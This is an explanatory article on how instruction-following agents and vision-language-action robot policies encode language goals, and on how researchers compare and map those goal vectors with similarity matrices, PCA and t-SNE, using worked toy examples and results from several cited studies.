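# Interpreting Learned Goal Representations in Agents That Follow Language Instructions

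## How an agent turns an instruction into a goal

An instruction-following agent is a program that takes in a sentence such as "go to the red torch", along with images of its surroundings, and outputs actions. Most such agents are neural networks that learn words like "red" and "torch" through training rather than from written definitions. Training adjusts the network's weights until the agent mostly does what the sentence asks, and whatever the network has learned about those words is stored in long lists of numbers. Researchers who study learned goal representations try to determine from these numbers which instructions the network represents similarly, which properties of a goal it encodes, and whether the encoded information affects what the agent does.

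The instruction encoder is the part of the agent that turns an instruction into a list of numbers, called the goal vector. A goal representation is any activity inside the network that carries information about the task, including the goal vector. The evidence comes from small agents in simulated rooms and grids, most of them from 2017 to 2020, and from much larger robot policies of the last few years.

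### Reinforcement learning with a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ and draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of every action in that state. This policy is enough for a single task. To cover many tasks with one network, researchers add a goal $g$ as a second input, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and the reward also depends on $g$.

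Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, set the problem out in the usual way. A goal holds for a whole episode, and the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_g(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. In the simplest case $r_g$ is 1 when the new state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. Walking into a red torch earns 1 under "go to the red torch" and 0 under "go to the blue torch", although the picture on the screen and the agent's movements are identical. With a reward this sparse, that difference is all that pushes the network to treat the two goals differently.

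The goal can take many forms. The simplest is a one-hot goal, a row of zeros with a single 1 whose position is the goal's index. Any two one-hot goals are equally far apart, so the input doesn't indicate that a red torch is more like a red pillar than like a blue keycard. A sentence does indicate this, because "red torch" and "red pillar" share a word. Whether a trained network uses the shared word has to be tested.

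### "Go to the red torch", step by step

In *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) built an agent simple enough to trace from input to output. It acts in ViZDoom, a research version of the first-person shooter Doom. Each episode puts the agent in a room with five objects, one of them correct, drawn from torches, pillars, suits of armour, keycards and skull-shaped keys in several colours and sizes. There are 70 instructions of the form "Go to the X". The researchers trained the agent on 55 and held back 15 with combinations of attribute and object it had not seen. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and an episode ends when it touches any object or after 30 steps. In the easy mode the objects stand in a row in front of the agent, and in the hard mode they can be anywhere, including behind it. The same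 words can refer to different objects in different episodes, since "the red object" may be a keycard in one and a torch in another.

A lookup table converts each word of the instruction into a vector. In the nearly identical network that Chan and colleagues built later, each word vector has 32 numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes these vectors one at a time. It maintains a list of 256 numbers, and at each word it computes how much of the list to keep and how much to overwrite. The list after the GRU processes "torch" is the goal vector, $x_L$.

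Meanwhile a convolutional network turns the 300-by-168-pixel image into a stack of 64 feature maps, $x_I$. Each feature map is a coarse grid over the image, and each cell holds the strength of one learned visual pattern at that spot. Assuming no padding at the edges, the filter sizes and strides give 8 by 17 cells per map.

Now the two streams meet. A fully connected layer maps the 256 numbers of the goal vector to 64 numbers, one per feature map, and a sigmoid function squeezes each of them into the range between 0 and 1. Chaplot and colleagues call the result the attention vector; "gates" is a plainer name. With $W$ and $b$ for the layer's learned weights and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid,

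$$a_L = \sigma(W x_L + b), \qquad M_{GA}[i,j,k] = a_L[i]\cdot x_I[i,j,k].$$

Gate $i$ multiplies every cell of map $i$. A gate near 0 suppresses the map's visual pattern across the whole image, and a gate near 1 leaves it nearly unchanged. The gates don't encode positions, so the location of the torch has to come from the image. If one map responded to red surfaces, another to torch-like shapes and a third to green surfaces, "go to the red torch" would set the first two gates near 1 and the third near 0.

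The gated maps pass through a layer of 256 units and then into a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent unit that carries another 256 numbers from step to step. This memory matters because the target may be out of sight and the agent may have already turned past it. A final layer converts the LSTM's output into probabilities for the three actions.

After training by reward in the hard rooms, this agent reached the correct object in 83% of episodes with familiar instructions and 73% with held-out ones. A version that concatenated the goal vector with the image features reached it in 24% and 12%. Chan and colleagues got 73% on familiar instructions when they reran the published code on a limited computing budget, so the 83% may be hard to reproduce. The gates were fairly easy to interpret. Gate 18 was high for instructions about armour, gate 8 for skull keys and gate 36 for pillars, while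 no single gate was high for all the instructions that said only "object". Chaplot and colleagues observed these values without altering them, so they found a correlation between words and gates but did not test how forcing gate 18 shut would change the agent's behaviour.

The instruction affects the action only through the gates, and $W$ maps the goal vector's 256 numbers to 64. At least 192 independent directions in the goal vector therefore have no effect on the gates or on behaviour, so two instructions can have different goal vectors and still produce the same behaviour.

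### FiLM and cross-attention

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, generalises the gate. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, developed it for answering questions about pictures. From the text, a network computes two numbers for each feature map $c$, a scale $\gamma_c$ (unrelated to the discount above) and a shift $\beta_c$:

$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c.$$

FiLM's scale and shift are unbounded, so the text can amplify a feature map, flip its sign or raise it everywhere, whereas a sigmoid gate can only turn it down. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) describes gated attention as FiLM without the shifts, applied only at the output layer. Perez and colleagues note that concatenation amounts to a shift with the scale fixed at 1. This restriction may be part of why concatenation did so badly in Doom.

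Gates and FiLM, in the form given here, both squeeze the sentence into one vector before it touches the image. Cross-attention keeps the words apart. Each position in the receiving part of the network, say one patch of the image or one future movement, computes a query vector $q$. Each word supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the position receives the weighted sum

$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

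where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A position concerned with shape can draw mainly on "torch" while its neighbour draws on "red". For anyone trying to read the goal this is a nuisance: the instruction stays spread over a row of vectors, one per word or word fragment, and a researcher who wants a single goal vector has to choose a position or take an average. Gating survives in current robots too. *APT* (2026) uses a gated fusion to feed language and vision features into every attention layer of its movement generator.

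### Vision-language-action models

Robot policies now commonly start from a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet. Training it to output movements as well makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA with two parts. PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, processes the camera images and the instruction as one sequence of vectors. A separate action expert with 300 million parameters takes the robot's joint angles, attends to that sequence, and produces the next 50 movements together, using a method called flow matching. In training, the researchers blend a demonstrated block of movements $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the expert learns to predict the direction from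 the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. The system learns entirely by imitation, from about 10,000 hours of its developers' own demonstrations plus a public collection. Earlier VLAs had no action expert and produced movements as discrete tokens, the way a language model produces words.

Models differ in how they turn an instruction into movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor of $\pi_0$, with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the action expert and the language model share their attention layers, so language can enter at every layer. GR00T N1.7 has a separate 32-layer movement generator with cross-attention, and a mask lets it attend to the words only at every fourth layer.

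### BabyAI and LIBERO

BabyAI is a two-dimensional grid world that takes far less compute to run than Doom. The agent sees the 7-by-7 patch of cells in front of it and moves among balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. It can pick things up, put them down and unlock doors. A small formal grammar generates about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ instructions, from "go to the red ball" to chains of several tasks joined by "then" or "after you". The platform has 19 levels of difficulty and a hand-written bot that can solve any task to provide demonstrations. The grammar fixes the meaning of every instruction, so researchers can always compare the agent's activity with the correct answer.

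LIBERO is the usual simulated test for VLAs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, made 130 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction, 50 demonstrations by a human operator and a formal success condition such as On(A, B). Three suites of ten tasks isolate one kind of variation each:

- In LIBERO-Spatial the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
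- In LIBERO-Object every task concerns a different object.
- In LIBERO-Goal the objects and their layout stay the same and only the task changes.

The remaining 100 tasks mix all of these, and ten long ones among them form a separate suite, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. In LIBERO-Goal, tasks differ only in their instructions, whereas in the other suites an agent can identify the task from the look of the table and may score well even if it ignores the instruction.

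### What training asks of the encoder

An agent can learn from reward, as above, or from demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, training reduces the difference between the network's action and the demonstrator's at every step. Chaplot and colleagues tried both methods on the same gated network. In easy rooms, the success rate was 97% with cloning and 100% with reward. In hard rooms, it was 36% with cloning and 83% with reward, and the researchers attributed cloning's larger drop to the exploration that hard rooms require. Where demonstrations work, they can take fewer episodes than learning from reward. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on a one-room BabyAI level that requires going to a named object among distractors. Reaching 99% success took roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations, compared with about a million episodes of trial and error.

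Reward alone can also fail. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) put an agent in front of two objects with a one-word instruction and saw no learning after millions of episodes. The agent learned once they added side tasks, including predicting the next image and predicting the instruction's words from the current view. The word-prediction task ties words to appearances directly, so any tidy structure inside that agent comes partly from the side tasks and not only from the reward.

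The two methods affect the goal representation differently. An agent that learns from reward in a room full of random distractors has to use the words, because choosing the wrong object earns no reward or a penalty. Cloning trains the network only to match the demonstrator, and where the images already predict the demonstrator's next movement, the instruction doesn't improve the match. This problem depends on the data as much as the method, since reward training has it too if the room contains a single object. But it is common in robot datasets, which have fixed scenes.

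The encoder's training also affects what its output can show about the agent. Chaplot's GRU started from random weights, so everything it encodes about "red" came from the task. Chan and colleagues compared such a GRU with one-hot goals and with a sentence encoder that was pretrained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then frozen while the agent learned. If colours cluster in a frozen encoder's output, the clusters reflect its text data and existed before the agent took a step. A policy may also fail to use the information that a pretrained encoder provides. Liu and colleagues gave their LIBERO policies embeddings from the pretrained language model BERT, and full task descriptions worked no better than bare task IDs. The policies may have used each sentence only as a label for its task.

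VLAs fall at different points between these cases. *VLM4VLA* (2026) fine-tunes the entire vision-language model on robot data, including the word embeddings. Many recent systems instead shield the vision-language model from the action expert's gradients, the corrections that training sends backwards through a network. According to *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2 block these gradients and train the vision-language model on action tokens and semantic tasks. For the LIBERO version of MolmoAct2 in *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), the vision-language model stays frozen while the expert trains, and then a final round of training on LIBERO lets the expert's gradients through. Each VLA therefore needs checking to see whether learning to move has reshaped its language side.

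### Where to look for the goal

A researcher can record activity at several points between the instruction and the agent's movement, and recordings from each point miss different information. No agent discussed here has all of these points. Chaplot's agent has no action expert, for example, and a VLA usually doesn't have the 64 gates.

| Place | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
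| Word embeddings | Whether the network stores "red" near "blue", or "torch" near "pillar" | How words combine, or anything about the current episode |
| Goal vector | Which whole instructions the encoder treats as alike | What the agent sees or has done; whether later layers use the difference |
| Gates, or FiLM scales and shifts | Which visual features the instruction turns up or down | Where the target is; what each feature map detects |
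| Fused features | Whether something in view matches the instruction | Whether a readable "red torch" came from the words or from the picture |
| Memory | What the agent has passed and which stage of the task it is in | Whether a readable goal is more than a by-product of recent views and actions |
| Action expert | What information arrives just before movement | Which of two goals is active, when both call for the same movement |

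Much confusion in this literature arises because the phrase "goal representation" is used for three different things. One is an encoding of the sentence. The ViZDoom list contains both "tall green torch" and "green tall torch", which name the same target. If the agent's goal vectors for these two phrases differ, the difference reflects wording, which is fine, but we can learn little from it about how the agent groups its goals.

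Another is a record of the agent's current subgoal. One BabyAI instruction ends in "open a door", and a green door in that maze needs a green key, which the instruction doesn't mention. An agent on its way to that key may well store something like "green key" in its memory. The goal vector cannot contain this subgoal, because the encoder computes the vector from the instruction alone and it doesn't change between steps.

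The internal activity that controls an agent's actions may be neither its encoding of the instruction nor its representation of a subgoal. BabyAI's simplest level has one object in an empty room, so an agent can solve it without understanding language, even if its encoder arranges the instructions neatly. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found something similar in large robot policies. All five VLAs they studied encoded the instruction, but in four of them it had less influence than vision whenever the scene alone revealed the task. Wulff and Cangelosi add that when a reworded instruction shifts a model's internal activity, its behaviour need not depend on the shift. Researchers can study the encoding of the sentence by comparing goal vectors, and subgoals by reading the agent's memory over time, but to find what controls the action they have to change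 the internal activity and observe what the agent does.

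## Measuring how alike two goals are inside the agent

The numbers in a goal vector have no labels, so we learn almost nothing from one vector alone and more from comparing two. If the vectors for "red torch" and "blue torch" are nearly identical, the encoder represents the two instructions as nearly the same goal. If the vectors for all the torch instructions are close together, the encoder has grouped them, either because they share a word or because they refer to the same kind of object.

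The procedure comes from neuroscience. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe it for the patterns of brain activity that different pictures evoke, and note that the patterns can also come from a hidden layer of a neural network.

### From goal vectors to a similarity matrix

1. Choose a fixed set of instructions. The choice colours everything that follows. Of the 70 ViZDoom instructions that Chaplot and colleagues wrote, 28 say only "object", 18 name torches and 13 name pillars, which leaves 11 for keycards, skull keys and armour together. Sixteen pairs contain the same words in a different order. Any average over this set mostly describes torches, pillars and unspecified objects.
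2. Give each instruction to the trained encoder and save the goal vector. In the Doom agents the encoder never receives the image, so one pass per instruction is enough. In a VLA that mixes words and image from the first layer, the activity changes with the scene, and the researcher has to hold the scene fixed or average over many scenes.
3. Compute the correlation distance between the vectors $u$ and $v$ of every pair:

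$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{(u-\bar u)\cdot(v-\bar v)}{\lVert u-\bar u\rVert\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert}.$$

4. Enter the results in a square table with one row and one column per instruction, sort both by object type, then colour, then size, and shade each cell by its value.

In the formula, $\bar u$ is the average of $u$'s components. The fraction is the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 when the components of one vector increase linearly with those of the other, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they decrease linearly. The distance therefore ranges from 0 to 2. Seventy instructions make 2,415 pairs, and the table of their distances is the similarity matrix. If the encoder groups goals by object type, the matrix has a dark square on its diagonal for each type.

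### A worked example with four goals

Suppose a goal vector has only four components, two for colour and two for object type. Let red torch be (1, −1, 2, −2), blue torch (−1, 1, 2, −2), red pillar (1, −1, −2, 2) and blue pillar (−1, 1, −2, 2). Each vector's components average zero, and each has a squared length of 10. The dot product of red torch and blue torch is −1 − 1 + 4 + 4 = 6, so their correlation is 6/10. The whole matrix of correlations is:

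| | Red torch | Blue torch | Red pillar | Blue pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red torch | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Blue torch | 0.6 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Red pillar | −0.6 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Blue pillar | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The torches form one block and the pillars another. Type outweighs colour here because its components are twice as large as colour's. Colour still affects similarity, since the red torch is less opposed to the red pillar (−0.6) than to the blue pillar (−1).

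The entries of the matrix are mainly useful in comparison with one another, because their absolute values are easy to misread. If the colour components have size $c$ and the type components have size $t$, two goals that share only their type correlate at $(t^2-c^2)/(t^2+c^2)$. This is 0.6 when $c=1$ and $t=2$, but 0 when $c=t$, even though the two goals still share half their components.

The order of the goals also matters, because someone who judges the matrix by eye tends to see the grouping they sorted for. Listing both red goals before both blue ones wouldn't change any of the numbers, but it would move the 0.6s away from the diagonal, and the blocks would disappear.

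### When another measure would change the picture

Cosine similarity is the same fraction without subtracting the averages. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) showed in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* that the two formulas agree when each vector's components average zero. The components average exactly zero in the toy example and nearly zero in common word embeddings. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, gives the same ranking in the toy example. Red torch is 2.8 from blue torch, 5.7 from red pillar and 6.3 from blue pillar.

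Correlation and Euclidean distance can disagree when vectors differ in length. Doubling the red torch vector to (2, −2, 4, −4) leaves its correlation with the original at 1, but the Euclidean distance between them is 3.2, which is greater than the distance from the original to blue torch. Whether this matters depends on how the network uses length. In the Doom agent, a longer goal vector pushes the gates closer to 0 or 1, so length can affect behaviour in ways that correlation doesn't capture.

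A component shared by all the goal vectors distorts the correlations more. One is likely in ViZDoom, where every instruction begins with "Go to the". If we add (0, 0, 6, −6) to all four toy vectors, red torch correlates at 0.99 with red pillar and at 0.97 with blue torch, so colour appears to outweigh type. The Euclidean distances don't change, because the shared component cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes the same contrast for brain data. One remedy is to subtract the average vector of the whole set from every vector before correlating, which Zhelezniak and colleagues describe as common practice with word embeddings. The correlation formula doesn't do this, since it subtracts from each vector only the average of that vector's own components.

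A few extreme components can also dominate both cosine and Pearson correlation. In such cases, Zhelezniak and colleagues recommend rank correlation, which replaces each component with its rank within the vector. A GRU's outputs stay between −1 and 1, which limits the problem in the Doom agents, but the layers of a large robot policy have no such bound. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses Euclidean distance to cluster 24,000 internal vectors from GR00T N1.5, a VLA that learned by imitation, and concludes that no single distance measure suits all of the model's layers.

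### Three encoders in the same agent

An early study by Chan and colleagues set the pattern for work on language goals. They trained the gated Doom network by reinforcement learning with three different encoders. Their agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Because reward is sparse, they added advice in hindsight. If the agent is told to go to the armour but walks into a blue torch, a program that plays the teacher stores the episode again under "Go to the blue torch", with a reward of 1, and once more under an instruction the agent did not fulfil, with a reward of 0. Without this advice, none of the three versions succeeded in more than 12% of episodes on the instructions it trained on. Advice during only the first 1% of training raised all three to between 70% and 76% on single goals.

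Each encoder passes 256 numbers to the gating layer. The GRU, trained from scratch, outputs 256 numbers directly. InferLite, the frozen pretrained sentence encoder, outputs 4,096, which a linear layer trained with the agent reduces to 256. The one-hot version learns a vector for each instruction independently, without access to the words.

Chan and colleagues then took the agents trained on single goals and computed a similarity matrix for each encoder over all 70 instructions. The GRU and InferLite matrices had very similar blocks, which followed colour and shape. The one-hot matrix had almost no correlation off the diagonal. t-SNE plots, which place similar vectors close together in two dimensions, likewise showed clusters for the two language encoders and a scatter for one-hot.

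The success rates, averaged over 100 episodes, look quite different from the matrices:

| Encoder | Single goals, trained | Single goals, held out | Combined goals, trained | Combined goals, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 80% | 76% | 97% | 83% |
| InferLite | 80% | 76% | 88% | 62% |
| One-hot | 80% | not possible | 24% | not possible |

A combined goal joins two instructions, as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar". The rooms for combined goals were easier because they had five objects, all in view from the start, while the rooms for single goals were larger and had seven objects scattered around them. This probably explains why the GRU and InferLite agents did better on trained combined goals than on trained single ones. Only comparisons within a column are fair. One-hot has no held-out results because it has no learned vector for an instruction the agent never trained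 on.

On single goals, the agent did just as well without any visible similarity structure. This makes sense because with 55 training instructions it needs 55 vectors that each lead to the right object, and the reward is the same whether or not the vectors for two kinds of torch lie close together. The tidiness of the similarity matrix is therefore not evidence of how competent the agent is.

### Why unrelated goals correlate near zero

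The blank one-hot matrix is what we would expect by chance. The dot product of two vectors of 256 independent random numbers that average zero is a sum of 256 positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms, about 16 here, while the product of the two lengths grows with the number itself, 256. The correlation is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, so it is typically about 16/256, or 0.06, above or below zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the general rule, a spread of $1/\sqrt{m}$ for vectors of $m$ numbers.

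By this rule, a correlation of 0.6 between two 256-number vectors is nearly ten times the chance spread. The largest correlation among 2,415 random pairs would be only a little above 0.2. In the four-number toy example, 0.6 would be unremarkable. But the rule holds only for vectors without a common part, so it suits one-hot goals much better than sentences that all start the same way. Even an untrained GRU would give similar outputs for sentences that share words, so a fair test of learning has to account for that similarity.

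The one-hot matrix may also understate what the agent learned, for two reasons. First, 930 of its 2,415 pairs involve at least one of the 15 held-out instructions, whose vectors presumably kept their random starting values. Second, at any moment in training, the gating layer can adjust a goal vector along at most 64 of 256 directions. If the vectors start out random, much of that randomness survives and weakens the correlations, even between two goals that open nearly the same gates. Chan and colleagues compared the vectors before the gating layer. Comparing the goals by their 64 gate values instead would show whether the one-hot agent had grouped them after all, at the point where the grouping could affect behaviour.

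### What the success on combined goals shows

The three encoders differ sharply on combined goals. At least 45 of the training instructions could be paired, giving hundreds of combinations. The one-hot agent has to learn each combination as an unrelated task, so nothing it learns from "red torch and pillar" helps directly with "red torch and blue keycard". An encoder that processes words can reuse what it has learned about "red torch" in every combination that contains it.

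The experiment doesn't establish that the blocks in the matrix caused the success. The matrices come from agents trained on single goals, while the 97%, 88% and 24% figures come from other agents trained on combined goals. The encoders also differ in more than their similarity structure. The GRU and InferLite versions share weights across instructions and the one-hot version doesn't, and sharing weights could produce both the blocks and the success. Block structure also can't be the whole explanation, because the two language encoders had very similar blocks but were 21 percentage points apart on held-out combined goals. A more direct test would assign a trained GRU's vectors to the wrong instructions and train a new agent on them. The vectors would keep their geometry but no longer match the instructions' meanings. If the similarity itself helps, this agent should learn more slowly than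 one with the correct assignment.

Each success rate also comes from only two training runs with different random seeds. Two runs are enough to distinguish 24% from 88%, but they are weak evidence for ranking the GRU (97%) above InferLite (88%), given standard deviations of 4 and 5 points across the runs.

The pretrained encoder, unlike the others, enabled the agent to handle some synonyms it had never seen. Chan and colleagues replaced one word in each single-goal instruction with such a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red" or "lantern" for "torch". The InferLite agent still succeeded in 66% of episodes with trained instructions (down from 80%) and 62% with held-out ones (down from 76%). The similarity between vectors plausibly contributes here, because "crimson torch" can lead the agent to the right object only if its vector resembles that of "red torch" in the ways the gates respond to.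 But the figures overstate how many synonyms the agent understood. Some replacements, such as "approach" for "go to", don't affect the choice of object, and in a room with only one torch an agent can ignore "crimson".

### What later studies added

The closest successor is *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026). The researchers trained ten networks instead of two. Their BabyAI agent learned by behavioural cloning from 10,000 demonstrations, with a language encoder trained from scratch. Its 108 instructions combined six phrases ("go to", "pick up", "escape from" and three synonyms) with three object types and six colours. The researchers computed a matrix of cosine similarities between the agent's 128-number goal vectors and compared it with matrices for the same sentences from pretrained language models.

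Milano and Nolfi measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each instruction, they found the 15 most similar instructions in each matrix and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. The overlap was about 0.7 with the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 0.13 for random vectors. It was 0.35 with BERT and 0.31 with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They also shuffled the sentence labels of one matrix 1,000 times and found that the real overlap was above chance ($p<0.001$).

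The scores for shorter lists suggest that an overlap of 0.7 reflects coarse rather than detailed agreement about meaning. With the three language models, the overlap was about 0.05 for the single nearest neighbour, 0.25 for the nearest five and 0.46 for the nearest ten. If both systems picked neighbours at random from the same pool of about 21 instructions, the scores would be 0.05, 0.24 and 0.48 for these lists and 0.71 for the longest, almost exactly what the researchers measured. BabyAI's grammar produces groups of roughly that size, since 18 instructions share each opening phrase and 18 share each colour. The agent and the language models may therefore agree on broad groups but on little within them. The shuffling test can't distinguish this from detailed agreement, because shared groups alone would be enough to pass it. Milano and Nolfi also caution that geometric similarity doesn't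 establish that two systems use their representations in the same way.

Other researchers have applied the method to representations other than goal vectors. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) builds similarity matrices over the states an agent encounters, to test whether different reinforcement learning algorithms treat symmetrical situations alike. *VLA-Trace* (2026) applies a related score, centred kernel alignment, to $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, two robot policies trained by imitation. The score measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. The study uses it to compare the original vision-language model, the pretrained robot policy and the version fine-tuned for a task. It then blocks selected attention connections to test whether the policy needs those representations to produce its movements.

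## Drawing the goals as a map

The blocks in a similarity matrix are hard to see unless someone has sorted the rows, but a map needs no sorting. Each goal vector becomes a dot on a plane, and ideally goals that the encoder represents as similar lie close together. Goal vectors often have 100 or more dimensions and the plane has only two, so nearly every map loses some information. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) review the available methods and recommend using maps to find hypotheses, then testing them separately. Work on goal vectors most often uses principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE.

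### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average goal vector from every goal vector and finds the direction along which the centered vectors vary most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A two-dimensional map uses the first two directions as its axes. No other linear projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance.

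For the four toy goals of the previous section, the first axis is object type, with torches at 2.8 and pillars at −2.8, and it accounts for 80% of the variance. The second axis is colour, with values of 1.4 and −1.4, and it accounts for the other 20%. The map is exact because these vectors differ only in type and colour. The shared component that distorted the correlations has no effect here, because PCA removes the average.

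Suppose each goal also has a size, short or tall, which shifts two further components by 0.5 each. Size accounts for only 5% of the variance, so neither axis includes it, and the short and tall red torches appear at the same point. Dots that are far apart on a PCA map are therefore also far apart in the full representation, but neighbouring dots may differ in a direction that the map leaves out. The agent may still depend on that direction, since a later layer can multiply a small difference by a large weight.

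### t-SNE and perplexity

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives up on preserving distances and tries to preserve neighbours. It first converts the distances from each goal $x_i$ into shares of attention that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Close goals get large shares and distant goals get almost nothing. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the shares fall off with distance, and the algorithm chooses it separately for each goal so that every goal's shares have the same perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of the shares in bits, and it measures the effective number of neighbours. If a goal's shares are equal for 20 other goals and zero for the rest, the perplexity is 20.

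The algorithm averages the two shares of each pair and divides by the number of goals, which gives $p_{ij}$. It computes a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ for the dots on the plane, proportional to $1/(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)$, and moves the dots in small steps to reduce

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Placing two close neighbours far apart on the map adds a lot to the sum, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ becomes small. A pair that was far apart in the original space adds little wherever its dots end up. t-SNE therefore shows local groups well but is unreliable about how those groups are arranged relative to each other.

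### What not to read from a t-SNE plot

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because each point's width $\sigma_i$ adapts to the local density. A large cluster of "grasp" goals on the map is therefore not evidence that the encoder represents them as more varied than the "go" goals.

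Distances between clusters are also unreliable. With three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another, the map showed the layout well at perplexity 50 but made the clusters look equidistant at lower values. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret these distances anyway, and that they also commonly use PCA to identify clusters, a task for which it is less suitable.

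A single run can also mislead. At perplexity 2, pure noise in 100 dimensions appeared to form distinct clusters, and some datasets gave different pictures on repeated runs with identical settings. *Beyond Actions* (2026), which presents a VLA trained on demonstrations, maps the model's representations of the effects of its movements. It handles this problem well by reporting the perplexity (30) and random seed and including a second figure showing that the apparent geometry changes with the settings.

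Even a cluster that appears in many runs may be barely separate in the original vectors. The proof in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged. The addition multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the map stays the same too.

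In the toy example, the squared distances from red torch are 8 to blue torch, 32 to red pillar and 40 to blue pillar. If we add 1,000 to each squared distance, the distances themselves become 31.7, 32.1 and 32.2. The torches are now hardly closer to each other than to the pillars, yet t-SNE draws the same picture. This can happen in a trained agent when random starting values remain after training, since they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show an extreme outlier as an outlier, so a goal whose representation is far from all the others may appear among them on the map.

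To check a visible cluster, a researcher has to go back to the original vectors. The silhouette score is a convenient measure. For each goal, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

averaged over all goals. It is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups, near 0 for groups that barely separate, and negative where groups overlap. With torches and pillars as the groups, the toy goals score 0.53 before the constant is in place and 0.01 after. The similarity matrix would reveal the same change. Neither check shows where a real cluster came from, so the comparison with an untrained encoder still matters.

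### IMAGINE, an agent that learns from descriptions

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) presented an early map of language goals in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. Their agent, IMAGINE, acts in a two-dimensional world called Playground, where each scene contains three objects out of 32 types, such as cats, cactuses, sofas and water. The agent receives a list of each object's features, including type, colour, size and position, rather than an image. It can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies.

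IMAGINE picks its own goals instead of receiving instructions. At the end of each episode, a program that plays a social partner describes the outcome, for instance "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and adds the rest to its list of goals. Any goal on the list that the partner didn't mention counts as not achieved. The agent uses these examples to train a reward function, a classifier that predicts from the state and a goal whether the goal has been met. The instruction encoder, an LSTM that turns each goal into a vector of 100 numbers, trains together with this classifier. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as its reward. The geometry of the goal vectors therefore comes from learning to judge outcomes, and the policy uses the vectors without changing them.

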